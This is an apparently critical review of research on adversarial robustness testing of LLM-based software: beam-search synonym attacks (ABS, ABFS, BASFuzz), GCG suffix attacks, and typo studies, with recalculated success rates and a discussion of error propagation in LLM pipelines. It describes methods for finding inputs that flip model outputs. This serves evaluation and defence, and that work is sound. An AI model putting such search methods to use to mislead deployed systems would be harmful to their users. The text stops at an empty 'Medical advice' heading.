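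BASFuzz, by Xiao and colleagues, extends the approach to translation. In the paper's opening example, a German contract clause permits a party to terminate. After slight changes to the wording of the prompt and the clause, the software's English translation obliges the party to terminate.

BASFuzz combines beam search with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that the search does not get stuck. The chance of accepting one falls as a "temperature" drops, but in BASFuzz this chance falls slowly. The search looks for inputs that make translations worse, yet a candidate whose translation scores 0.1 better than the original has a 90% chance of acceptance at the start and about 83% after 20 rounds. Later steps decide which accepted candidates stay in the beam.

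### How often the searches succeed

Xiao and colleagues tested ABS on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and 70B, InternLM2 20B and Yi 34B. For each model, they drew 1,000 examples from each of three datasets (financial news, general news and film reviews). They left out examples the model misclassified before any change to the input, and ran each experiment three times.

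They compared ABS with five earlier methods. PWWS, TextFooler and TextBugger search for damaging replacements, while CheckList and StressTest rely more on prepared types of change. These are the average success rates over the five models, in percent:

| Method | Financial news | General news | Film reviews | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 86.4 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 81.5 |
| PWWS | 79.4 | 54.9 | 70.3 | 68.2 |
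| TextFooler | 80.0 | 51.9 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| TextBugger | 75.8 | 49.5 | 60.2 | 61.8 |
| CheckList | 50.8 | 19.7 | 28.7 | 33.1 |
| StressTest | 42.5 | 13.5 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The abstract of the revised version, from March 2025, reports an average of 86.1% for ABS, but the 15 published results average 81.5%. The average that Xiao and colleagues give for PWWS matches its results, so ABS leads PWWS by about 13 percentage points, not the 18 that the paper's two averages imply. The BASFuzz abstract has a similar problem, because its figure of 90.3% is the best of 15 translation results, which average 77.7%.

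A success rate depends on the search method as well as the software. On general news, StressTest changed Llama 2 13B's answer for 13% of examples and ABS did so for 75%. Someone who had used only StressTest might have called the model fairly robust. If the test cases are valid, each rate is a lower bound on the share of inputs with at least one failing version, because a better search could find more.

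### Longer texts

Xiao and colleagues observe that success rates fall as texts get longer. The financial news examples average 25 words and the general news examples 47. They say that StressTest's success rate fell from 70.9% on financial news to 13.5% on general news, but the published results for financial news average only 42.5%. All six methods did worst on general news, so the pattern holds even with the lower figure.

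This counts against any explanation based on the number of possible rewordings, which grows exponentially with length. If that number mattered most, longer texts should be easier to attack.

One likely reason for the opposite result is that longer texts often repeat the evidence for their label. A report on a football match may name the teams, the league, the scorers and the result, so replacing one word with a synonym cannot hide them all. The label of a short review may depend on one adjective. In the linear argument, a longer text gives the attacker more words to change, but each word may account for a smaller part of the margin.

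Weaknesses in the search also contribute to failures on long texts. When Xiao and colleagues removed the adaptive width and the backtracking from ABS, its success rate on Llama 2 13B fell from 96.4% to 89.2% on financial news, but from 74.6% to 47.6% on general news. They attribute the larger drop to early mistakes, which do more damage in long texts. So when a simple method fails on a long text, a rewording that changes the answer may still exist.

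The comparison does not isolate length, because the datasets also differ in subject, and the model has to identify a topic in one and a sentiment in the other two. A better test would shorten the same articles to several lengths. The apparent effect of length was much weaker when Xiao and colleagues ran ABS on five newer models for the BASFuzz paper. ABS had an average success rate of 74.0% on financial news and 71.3% on general news.

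### Whether a success is really a failure

A search will use any change that lowers its score, including one that reverses the meaning of the text. Such changes are very effective at reversing the label, so a strong search will find them unless the constraints rule them out. In the ABFS paper's opening example, "dampening" replaces "boosting", so the new answer may be correct.

Xiao and colleagues address this concern with constraints and three measures of quality. The change rate is the share of words that differ from the original. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, so fluent texts have low values. The third measure is the number of errors a grammar checker finds. Xiao and colleagues prefer these measures to human ratings because other researchers can reproduce the results.

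The measures take little compute and are repeatable, but none of them measures meaning. "Dampening" changes one word, fits the grammar and reads fluently. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in the AORTA paper that changing a text always risks false positives, by which they mean wrong answers caused by ungrammatical or inconsistent inputs.

The change rates also look smaller than they would if they covered only the user's text. ABS changed about 1.3% of the words on financial news. Changing one word in a 25-word text changes 4% of it, so the rate must include the prompt, which is about 80 words long for film reviews. With a prompt of that length, 1.3% is one or two words. Some of the changed words may be in the prompt, which matters to a developer choosing its wording but not to a user who cannot edit the prompt.

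A method's success depends heavily on how much of the input it may change. On general news with Mistral 7B, ABS succeeded 98.1% of the time and changed 9.1% of the words, while ABFS succeeded 43.4% of the time and changed 0.8%, or about one word per input. The methods differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that many of ABS's successes on this model needed substantial rewriting.

Successful ABS cases contained 5.9 grammatical errors on average, compared with 8.7 for StressTest, and BASFuzz's translation cases contained 12.5. ABS typically changed only three or four words, so some of the errors were probably there before the search began. Xiao and colleagues compare the testing methods only with one another. Without a count for the unaltered inputs, we can't tell how many errors the search added or how much less natural it made the text.

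Xiao and colleagues also found that test cases often work on a second model. Cases that ABS found on Llama 2 70B changed the 13B model's answer 82% to 88% of the time. They take this as a sign that models share weaknesses. It could also mean that some test cases are invalid, because any competent model should change its answer when the meaning of the text changes.

### What human readers make of the changes

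Other researchers have had people check such test cases, mostly for attacks on older classifiers. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes an example in which "enthusiastic" replaces "amateurish". Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 attacked texts, and the original label still applied in 67.6% of cases. If the same share applied to ABS, its success rate of 81.5% would fall to about 55%, though the attacks and models differ.

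That calculation may be too harsh, because people also disagree with some labels on unaltered texts. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) sets out a better comparison, between people's accuracy on the attacked texts and on the originals. If workers agreed with 90% of the original labels, the attacks would account for about 22 of the 32 percentage points of disagreement in *TCAB*.

*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) did make this comparison and reached a more favourable result. Workers labelled 100 attacked texts from each dataset and the 100 originals. On IMDB film reviews, their accuracy was only 2% lower on the attacked versions. IMDB reviews are usually long, so a few altered words may leave the overall opinion clear. The result also depends on the attack method, so a result for one method does not carry over to another.

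ABS, ABFS and PWWS all take their synonyms from WordNet. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), workers judged whether replacements preserved meaning, both as isolated word pairs and within a text. PWWS scored about as well as TextFooler on isolated pairs, but its score dropped when workers saw the context. The synonyms often had the wrong sense for the sentence, as "dull" arguably does in the film review. ABFS's similarity filter may remove some bad replacements, but it only compares words with words and does not check the sentence.

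The question workers are asked also affects the result. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even when the meaning has changed. It proposes asking directly whether the meaning is preserved. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) discusses criticism that most machine-made word replacements may be invalid under such strict criteria. In that study, people who wrote their own replacements under a set of validity rules preserved meaning and naturalness no better than the algorithms did. This suggests that changing a model's label without changing the meaning is difficult even for a careful writer.

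The human studies leave little doubt that some automated successes are invalid, but they do not provide a reliable estimate of the invalid share for LLM-based software. Estimating that share would require a few hundred ABS cases, the matching originals and several readers per text.

### Translations that score badly

Validity is harder still to judge in translation, where there is no single right answer. BASFuzz counts a success when the translation's BLEU score drops below 0.2. BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a reference translation:

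BLEU = BP × (P_1 × P_2 × P_3 × P_4)^(1/4)

P_n is the share of n-word sequences in the translation that also occur in the reference, and BP reduces the score of translations that are too short.

Suppose the reference is "The tenant may end the contract in these cases". A translation that reads "In such cases the tenant can terminate the agreement" means the same, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero. It would count as a failure. "The tenant must end the contract in these cases" turns a permission into an obligation, yet its score is

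(8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 3/6)^(1/4) ≈ 0.66

That is well above the threshold, so the BASFuzz paper's test could miss the kind of error in the paper's opening example. It could also flag a correct paraphrase as an error.

BASFuzz also allows replacements with a broader or narrower meaning, such as "car" for "vehicle". It ranks candidates by their similarity to the original word and keeps the top ten, but a similar word can still change the sentence's meaning. A faithful translation of the altered sentence should then differ from the reference translation, which stays the same. The 77.7% success rate therefore includes serious mistranslations, harmless differences in wording, and correct translations of a changed text.

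### Searching with the model's own confidence scores

ABS and ABFS guide their searches using the confidence scores that the model writes in its reply. A model may write 0.950 for many different inputs, or change the score without a matching change in its token probabilities. A search that relies on such scores may rank words badly and miss failures. Xiao and colleagues report that smaller models sometimes gave unstable or incorrect confidence scores during the tests, and attribute this to hallucination.

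Poor confidence scores mostly make a search less efficient. Random variation in the label can create false successes. On Llama 2 13B, ABS made roughly 360 to 450 queries for each success. Suppose the software draws tokens at random and gives the wrong label 0.5% of the time, whatever the wording. Over 400 queries, the chance of at least one wrong label is

1 − 0.995^400 ≈ 87%

The search would stop at that label and wrongly count the latest synonym as the cause. Repeating the whole experiment three times and averaging the success rates would not reveal the mistake, because it would recur each time. Running every final test case and its original input 20 times each would expose most of these mistakes.

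### Rare and common failures look the same

A search's success rate does not measure how common failures are, because a perfect search succeeds on every input whether one permitted version in a million changes the answer or half of them do.

One experiment in the ABFS paper suggests that worst-case behaviour can differ greatly from typical behaviour. Xiao and colleagues kept the search but, instead of substituting synonyms, inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. The success rate on Llama 2 13B fell from 95.7% to 11.2% on financial news, from 70.8% to 5.1% on general news, and from 98.1% to 1.5% on film reviews.

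The search still chose among the random edits, so these figures do not give the failure rate for random edits. The random version also made only 17% to 40% as many queries, which gave it fewer chances to succeed. Random character edits succeeded much more often, at 25% to 66%. Still, the results show that the high success rates depend on a supply of well-chosen replacements, and some of the synonyms may have worked because they changed the tone.

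A valid failure found by a search is useful even if it is rare. It proves that the software can go wrong on a reasonable input, gives developers a case to fix, and shows what a determined attacker could do. Developers can also run the same search on two versions of a program to see which is harder to break. *STELLAR* applies search to whole applications, including an in-car system that recommends venues, and counts the categories of failure as well as the failing inputs. A list of categories helps developers decide what to repair, but it doesn't show how often each failure would occur in use, because drivers may ask some kinds of question every day and others almost never.

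Estimating how often users encounter failures requires random sampling instead of a search. If 300 randomly drawn rewordings of an input all leave the answer unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the permitted rewordings of that input would change the answer. Real user messages would be a better sample, because people do not choose synonyms at random.

The success rates are also weak evidence about the dimension of the model's vectors. Xiao and colleagues describe ABS as tailored to the expansive feature space of LLMs, but the method has no access to that space. It searches combinations of words, and a wider beam and backtracking could help that search against any classifier, regardless of the dimension of its vectors.

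## Language models compared with older neural networks

The testing papers that call LLMs more sensitive than older networks also report that searches fool LLMs less often. In the AORTA paper, Xiao and colleagues write that PWWS, a search that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded 80.3% of the time on traditional networks and 68.2% of the time on LLMs. In the ABFS paper, Xiao and colleagues report that another search, TextFooler, succeeded on BERT 88.5% of the time for general news and 87.5% for film reviews, but only 38.4% and 49.0% of the time on Llama 2 70B. They treat the drop as a weakness of the search methods, but it would also occur if LLMs were harder to fool.

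Xiao and colleagues took the figures for older networks from earlier papers instead of running the searches on those networks themselves. Those papers roughly support the TextFooler comparison but not the PWWS comparison.

### TextFooler at the source

In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), Jin, Jin and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, an LSTM and the base version of BERT, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. They reported accuracy before and after the attack, not success rates. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5% on general news and from 86.0% to 11.5% on film reviews.

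The BERT figures in the ABFS paper are 100 minus the accuracy left after the attack, with the two datasets swapped. This subtraction wrongly counts texts that BERT misclassified before anyone changed them. Among the general news texts that BERT first classified correctly, the success rate was

(94.2 − 12.5)/94.2 = 86.7%

The same calculation gives 86.6% for film reviews, so the mistakes barely affect the comparison. The table applies it to the other two networks and adds TextFooler's results on all five LLMs in the AORTA paper, in percent:

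| Model | General news | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| LSTM | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 86.7 | 86.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.6 | 48.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 58.3 | 62.9 |
| InternLM2 20B | 49.6 | 83.6 |
| Yi 34B | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.4 | 49.0 |

TextFooler had a lower success rate on every LLM than on any of the older networks, though on film reviews its rate on InternLM2 was within three points of its rate on BERT. Llama 2 70B, the ABFS paper's example, had the lowest rate on general news and nearly the lowest on film reviews. On financial news, however, TextFooler succeeded 88.9% of the time on Llama 2 70B and 97.0% on Mistral 7B. Jin and colleagues did not use that dataset, so there is no BERT figure for comparison.

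The differences among the older networks also do not fit the claim about dimension. The convolutional network and the LSTM took in each word as a vector of 200 numbers, while BERT uses 768, but BERT was the hardest to fool. On general news, TextFooler changed 22.0% of the words for BERT, 18.6% for the LSTM and 15.2% for the convolutional network. BERT is also much deeper, with 12 layers to the LSTM's one, so these results do not show that wider vectors make a network harder to fool.

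Differences in the search may partly explain the gap between BERT and the LLMs. Changing 22% of a 43-word news text alters about nine words. On Llama 2 70B, successful cases changed 2.2% of the words in the prompt and text combined, or about three words if the prompt had about 80. The search on the LLM may have stopped sooner. It also relied on confidence scores that the model wrote in its reply, while Jin and colleagues' search used the networks' output probabilities. If the written scores were a poorer guide, the search would succeed less often even if the LLM were no more robust.

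### PWWS at the source

PWWS comes from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, by Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019). Their main results, with success rates calculated in the same way, are as follows, in percent:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Convolutional | 86.6 | 5.5 | 93.6 |
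| IMDB film reviews | LSTM | 84.9 | 2.0 | 97.6 |
| General news | Convolutional (characters) | 89.7 | 56.3 | 37.2 |
| General news | Convolutional (words) | 90.6 | 56.7 | 37.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 92.0 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Convolutional | 96.0 | 57.7 | 39.9 |

None of these figures matches the 80.3% in the AORTA paper, and their average, 58%, is lower than the 68.2% for LLMs. On general news, the only dataset both papers used, PWWS succeeded about 37% of the time on the older networks and 54.9% of the time on the LLMs, the reverse of the AORTA paper's comparison.

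*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, however, used a different set-up and reports that PWWS succeeded 79.9% of the time on a recurrent network, the type that includes LSTMs. If the same search can succeed 37% or 80% of the time on older networks, we can conclude very little from a 12-point difference between two papers.

The general news results are also not directly comparable. Xiao and colleagues let the search change the prompt as well as the text, which gave it more words to change. Ren and colleagues report an average length of 278.6 words for a general news text, while Jin and colleagues report 43 and Xiao and colleagues 47. The papers either used different texts or counted words differently.

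### Comparisons on the same data

Studies that run both kinds of model on the same inputs avoid some of these problems. The newest, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), compared eight LLMs with fine-tuned encoders, the same type of model as BERT. The models had to decide whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers removed all the nouns or verbs, or shuffled the words.

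These changes destroy meaning, so a model that keeps its accuracy is not necessarily robust. It may be picking up clues that have little to do with the text, such as a "not" that tends to mark contradictions. But the study deals well with a problem that affects every comparison of this kind, which is that the models start from different accuracies. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measure the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

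R = 100·(s_changed − c)/(s_clean − c)

Here s is the score and c is the score from guessing. With three possible answers, c is 33.3%. A model that falls from 90% to 60% keeps 47% of its above-chance performance, and one that falls from 60% to 45% keeps 44%. These shares are almost the same, although the first model loses twice as many points.

When nouns were removed from the test inputs, the choice of test mattered more than the kind of model. On MNLI, a widely used test, the encoder RoBERTa kept 72% and the seven LLMs that answered without reasoning kept 36% to 70%. On ANLI, for which annotators wrote statements meant to fool strong models, RoBERTa kept 24% and the LLMs kept 14% to 29%.

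The changes also pushed some LLMs towards a single answer. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI questions and, by raw accuracy, kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. To remove any constant preference for one answer, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score across all questions from its score on each question, then chose the highest. By that measure the model kept 49%, so raw accuracy alone would have made it look much more fragile than it was.

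For ordinary noise, the most direct comparison comes from Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Text*. They fine-tuned encoders and LLMs on the same clean news sentences in Bangla. Each model had to find the word that signals an event, such as an arrest or a flood, and assign it to one of 40 types. They then tested the models on automatic transcripts of television news and on the clean test sentences with simulated typos in 10% to 40% of the words. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every event type equal weight, on a scale from 0 to 100:

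| Model | Clean text | Transcripts | Typos | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT Large | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 14.6 |
| XLM-R Large | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 2.7 |

The first two models are encoders and the other two are LLMs. Typos lowered the encoders' scores far more. Their higher starting scores do not explain the gap, because the encoders also lost a larger share of their scores. Llama kept about 95% of its score on clean text, while XLM-R kept 84% and BanglaBERT 79%. XLM-R still had the highest score on text with typos.

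The transcripts contain different sentences from the clean test, so part of the loss on them may come from unfamiliar subjects and speech. Adding transcripts to the training data nearly eliminated the loss on transcripts for the two encoders in the table. Much of their apparent weakness there therefore came from gaps in their training data. The added transcripts reduced the loss from typos much less, from 18.7 to 16.4 points for BanglaBERT and from 9.2 to 8.8 for XLM-R.

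Sijan and colleagues also separated typos in the event word from typos elsewhere in the sentence. With 40% of the words damaged, the LLMs' advantage, particularly that of the larger ones, was mainly in recognising a misspelt event word. When only the surrounding words contained typos, most differences were not statistically significant, and XLM-R often beat the smaller LLMs.

One likely reason LLMs handle typos better than older neural networks is that their training data contains many misspellings. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offers this explanation for results on detecting personal data, such as names and addresses. On text with typos, an LLM had an F1 score of 0.869 on a scale from 0 to 1. SpaCy, which uses a smaller neural network, scored 0.522, and Presidio, which the paper treats as a rule-based tool, scored 0.659. The LLM also led in every other category, so its lead on typos reflects general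 ability as well as robustness.

Fine-tuned encoders can fail at much lower rates of noise. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) describes an XLM-RoBERTa model that learned to recognise Korean text written by an LLM. Its accuracy was very high on clean text but fell to nearly chance once the typo rate passed 3%. The researchers added typos only to the machine-written texts. If the detector had learned that typos suggest a human writer, it was using a reasonable clue, and the result may be weak evidence about tasks where typos carry no information. The experiment did not test a prompted LLM on the same task.

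### A case where the language models did worse

*ZeroGAR* (2026) reports the opposite result for models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. Attacks on the items' text reduced the accuracy of two kinds of LLM-based model by 21.2% and 20.3%, relative to their original accuracy. Graph neural networks, which combine information from linked items, lost 8.3%.

The researchers attribute this difference to the LLM-based models depending mainly on an item's own text, while a graph neural network can still use the item's links and the undamaged text of its neighbours. Among models that read the text directly, those built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and G1 lost more than 22%, compared with 16.1% for the older Vicuna 7B. A model that is better at processing text may rely on it more, and so lose more when the text is misleading.

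This result is evidence that replacing an older network with an LLM can make a system more sensitive to changes in text. It does not support the explanation based on dimension, because the systems received different information. Running the same attack on two models that take only text as input would test that explanation better.

### Success rates by model size

BASFuzz's claim that more parameters amplify sensitivity predicts that searches should succeed more often on larger models. The AORTA paper's results allow a rough check. These are average success rates over the three datasets, in percent, for ABS (Xiao and colleagues' own search) and PWWS:

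| Model | ABS | PWWS |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.5 | 73.3 |
| InternLM2 20B | 79.7 | 68.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.0 | 63.6 |

ABS succeeded less often on the three larger models, while PWWS showed no trend with size. Neither result supports the prediction. But the five models come from four families with different training data and tuning, so the drop for ABS is not good evidence that larger models are more resistant.

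The two Llama models make a fairer comparison. ABS's average success rate was about 12 points lower on the 70B model. Nearly all of the difference came from film reviews, where the rate fell from 94.4% to 61.9%. It fell only from 96.4% to 95.2% on financial news and from 74.6% to 70.9% on general news. Across all six search methods and three datasets, the larger model had the lower rate in 11 of 18 comparisons, only slightly more than half.

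Xiao and colleagues also tried each Llama model's test cases on the other model. These are the success rates for ABS cases, in percent:

| Dataset | Found on 13B, tried on 70B | Found on 70B, tried on 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 75.6 | 84.3 |
| General news | 58.0 | 88.1 |
| Film reviews | 52.4 | 82.3 |

Test cases found for the larger model worked better on the smaller one than the other way round, and this also held for the three other search methods tested. These results suggest that more parameters may increase robustness within a model family.

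Model size remains a plausible reason that the cases found on the 70B model transferred better. Larger changes, which might fool almost any model, could explain the result on financial news and film reviews, where these cases changed nearly twice as large a share of the words as those found on the smaller model. But on general news they changed a much smaller share, 1.9% compared with 9.1%, and still transferred better. The smaller model's lower accuracy could also contribute if the figures include texts that it misclassifies without any changes.

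### Studies designed to measure scale

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same public data, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. They replaced each model's last layer with one that outputs class scores and fine-tuned the model on 20,000 examples per task. The LLMs therefore worked much like older classifiers, with no written reply to interpret.

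The main attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to choose ten tokens to add to the end of a text. On film reviews, it succeeded almost 100% of the time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. On spam detection, however, it succeeded more often on a model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference on a task that involved choosing the longer of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more robust on two of four classification tasks.

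These results show that neither language models nor older neural networks are always more sensitive to small input changes. The results involve strings of odd tokens that an attacker adds on purpose, so they are better evidence of the worst case than of the effects of typos or rewording.

Other kinds of attack produce similar results. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) tested T5 models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded most often against a mid-sized model with 770 million parameters. For OPT, another family of models, success rates fell steadily as size increased. *PromptRobust* (2023) reports that smaller Llama 2 models sometimes outperformed larger ones under attacks on the prompt.

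*Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) describes attacks on four sizes of BERT, whose vectors have from 128 to 1,024 entries. After the attack, 14.3% of the largest model's answers exactly matched the right one, compared with 11.8% for the smallest, so wider vectors did not come with a lower score. The larger models probably also scored higher before the attack, so the difference may not mean that they were more robust.

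Model size seems to help somewhat more with typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that a 10% typo rate reduced the performance of small Gemma models by 9.9% and large ones by 3.7%, relative to their scores without typos. In the Bangla study, when the prompt defined the event types, Llama lost an average of 6.4 points with 1 billion parameters and 2.7 with 8 billion. Without the definitions, the smaller model lost less, 4.9 points compared with 6.9. This reversal contradicts Sijan and colleagues' claim that larger LLMs were consistently more robust.

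Models of the same size can differ far more in their sensitivity to typos than models of different sizes. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports tests of 41 models on requests to a digital assistant. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as that of Qwen2.5 7B, which lost 1.3 percentage points. The two models have the same number of layers and equally wide vectors, so neither property can explain the difference. The test used only one random set of typos on 500 requests, and 1.3 points is six or seven requests, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap of about ten points.

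Training is the obvious remaining difference, but studies disagree about which kind helps. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that models tuned to follow instructions were more robust to input changes than their base versions. In *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (2023), Llama 2 became less robust with each stage of tuning, even as its answers improved. The multilingual typo study found that instruction tuning raised scores without making models more robust. The three studies tested different input changes and measured quality differently, so each finding may be correct for its own tests.

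### The attacker's effort

Howe and colleagues found a much clearer pattern when they varied the amount of computation used in the attack. For every model size, the success rate rose smoothly as computation increased. Each success rate therefore applies only to a particular amount of computation, and two models are comparable only if the attacker uses a similar amount on each.

There is no obvious way to compare an attacker's effort across models of different sizes. The same number of attempts takes roughly 100 times as much computation on a model that is 100 times as large. Howe and colleagues therefore measure the attacker's computation as a fraction of the computation used to train the model. By this measure, additional computation often helped the attacker slightly less against larger models.

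An attacker of a commercial service may care more about the number of queries, because each one costs money and could attract attention. On general news, TextFooler averaged 228 queries per text to the convolutional network and 357 to BERT. Stopping both searches after 228 queries would make BERT look even more robust in comparison.

### What a fair comparison would need

Older classifiers have usually been trained on thousands of examples of their task, while an LLM often has only a prompt. Fine-tuning may teach a model to depend on a few words that are common in one dataset, and a prompted model may have small margins because it never learned exactly where the boundaries between the task's categories are. When the two react differently to a synonym, the cause could be the training or the network. The Bangla study fine-tuned both, and the LLMs still lost less, so prompting cannot fully explain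 their smaller losses. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) reports that GPT-4 withstood altered spam messages without fine-tuning, while Llama 13B was consistently robust after fine-tuning, but the paper takes its results for older classifiers from another study.

Calculating an attack's success rate only on texts that a model classified correctly beforehand can penalise the more accurate model. Suppose an older classifier gets 80 texts right, and an LLM gets the same 80 right plus 15 harder ones. An attack then makes both models misclassify the same 40 of the shared texts, and makes the LLM misclassify 12 of the harder ones. The success rate is 40/80, or 50%, for the older classifier and 52/95, or 55%, for the LLM. The LLM looks less robust, although the attack had the same result on every text that both models originally classified correctly. Counting only those shared texts avoids this problem.

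Search methods also tend to suit the models they were designed for. TextFooler and PWWS rely on exact probabilities, which LLM-based software often does not provide. Xiao and colleagues adjusted ABS's beam width to the dataset and the LLM, and they did not run ABS on BERT or any other older network. The simplest missing test would be to run it on one. If ABS beat the other searches by as much on BERT as it does on LLMs, its advantage would not depend on any special property of LLMs.

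The input to a language model also includes a prompt, which BERT's does not. If all the prompts in the AORTA tests are about as long as the one for film reviews, well over half of the words that a search may change are in the prompt. Running every search twice, once with the prompt fixed and once with it open to change, would show how much the prompt adds to the software's weaknesses. The results with a fixed prompt would also be comparable with BERT's.

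LLMs may also have an unfair advantage on public datasets, because the texts could have been in their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked this for their own tests, using the public training data for the OLMo models. Of 80 comparisons between questions whose source texts appeared in that data and questions whose source texts did not, only seven showed a clear difference, and these went in both directions. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation for their results, but they did not test typos or synonyms.

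### Sensitivity and exposure

LLM-based software can make more mistakes in total than an older neural network, even if it is less sensitive to each change, when it handles more inputs. Suppose typos make an older spam filter wrong on 2% of 10,000 messages a day, and an LLM-based assistant wrong on 1% of a million. The filter makes 200 such mistakes a day and the assistant makes 10,000.

Xiao and colleagues partly make this argument about exposure. They cite 24 billion visits to the 50 most popular LLM-based applications by August 2023, and argue that heavy use makes the effects of harmful inputs worse. That is a good reason to test the software, but it would apply just as well if LLMs were much more robust than the networks they replaced.

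People also use LLMs for tasks they never gave to older networks. A BERT classifier typically handles one type of text and chooses from a fixed set of labels. An LLM-based assistant accepts almost any request in any wording, and many applications may depend on the same model. A wording that triggers an error in the model can then cause failures in all of those applications, whereas separate classifiers would be less likely to share a weakness.

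## Language models at work inside software systems

When an LLM is part of a larger program, a change in its reply matters only if it affects what the rest of the program does. A trivial difference can cause a failure in some programs and have no effect in others.

### Parsers and thresholds

Many programs ask the model to reply in JSON, a format that labels each piece of data with a key. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, gives an example about a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The model was told to put the diagnosis under the key "answer" and the reasons under "explanation". With the original wording, it correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and used both keys. After a change of vocabulary, it made the same diagnosis but put it under the key "My answer is". A program that looks up "answer" would find nothing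 in the second reply, even though a doctor would read both replies the same way.

When Alkaeed changed the sentence structure instead, the model wrongly chose pulmonary edema and again used the wrong key. A strict parser would help here by rejecting a wrong diagnosis that a more lenient parser might pass on. Strict parsing therefore turns some harmless changes into failures, but it also exposes some silent errors.

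Alkaeed tested five models on samples of 100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. With the altered sentence structure, GPT-3.5's share of valid answers fell from 99.2% to 94.2%. Among the valid answers, the share that followed the format instructions fell from 98.9% to 93.3%. For a program that requires answers to be both valid and correctly formatted, the usable share (the product of the two shares) fell from about 98% to 88%, twice the drop in valid answers alone.

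These figures are weak evidence. Alkaeed also reports that ClinicalBERT and BioBERT followed the format instructions about 97% of the time without fine-tuning, which is hard to believe because such models do not write replies.

Thresholds can also magnify or absorb a change. Suppose a bank sends an investigator any message that an LLM gives a fraud score above 0.70. A typo that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80 has no effect, but one that lowers it from 0.71 to 0.69 keeps the message from the investigator. *QUIVER* (2026) describes the same problem in programs that chain several LLM calls. A poor final reply may come from many small changes that add up, or from one early change that crossed a threshold and switched the program to a different path. In a program with loops, that path may run different steps or retrieve different information.

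### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a program makes ten LLM calls in a row, and each step keeps its result under a harmless rewording with probability 0.98. If the steps are independent and any changed result carries through to the end, the whole chain keeps its result with probability

0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

A 2% chance of a change at each step has become an 18% chance for the chain.

If the steps do not fail independently, the chain's reliability could be as high as 98%, when every step fails on the same 2% of inputs. It could be as low as 80%, when each step fails on a different 2%. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure close to the worst case. Steps that use the same model on related text probably tend to fail on the same inputs, which would make the chain more reliable than that figure.

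Later steps can also undo a change, for example when a summary leaves out the detail that an earlier step got wrong. If each later step restores an altered result 30% of the time, the chain ends with the original result about 94% of the time.

Checks and retries help less than one might hope. Suppose a check after each step catches half of the changed results, and the program then runs the step again. If the second attempt succeeds 98% of the time, each step's reliability rises to

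0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99

and the chain's to about 90%. But the second attempt starts from the same wording that caused the problem. If it succeeds only half of the time, the chain reaches just 86%.

The position of a check in a chain of LLM agents also affects how many errors it catches. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) examines false statements in such chains, where the agents might be a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. Without a check, 60.7% of the false statements survived to the end, and a check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%. By then, earlier steps had removed the information needed to verify the statements. The probability that an error escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first handover to 89.3% at the last.

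That study concerns invented facts, but a misread input can go unnoticed in the same way. If the German contract permits termination but the English translation says it is required, a reviewer who sees only the translation cannot detect the error.

### Medical advice

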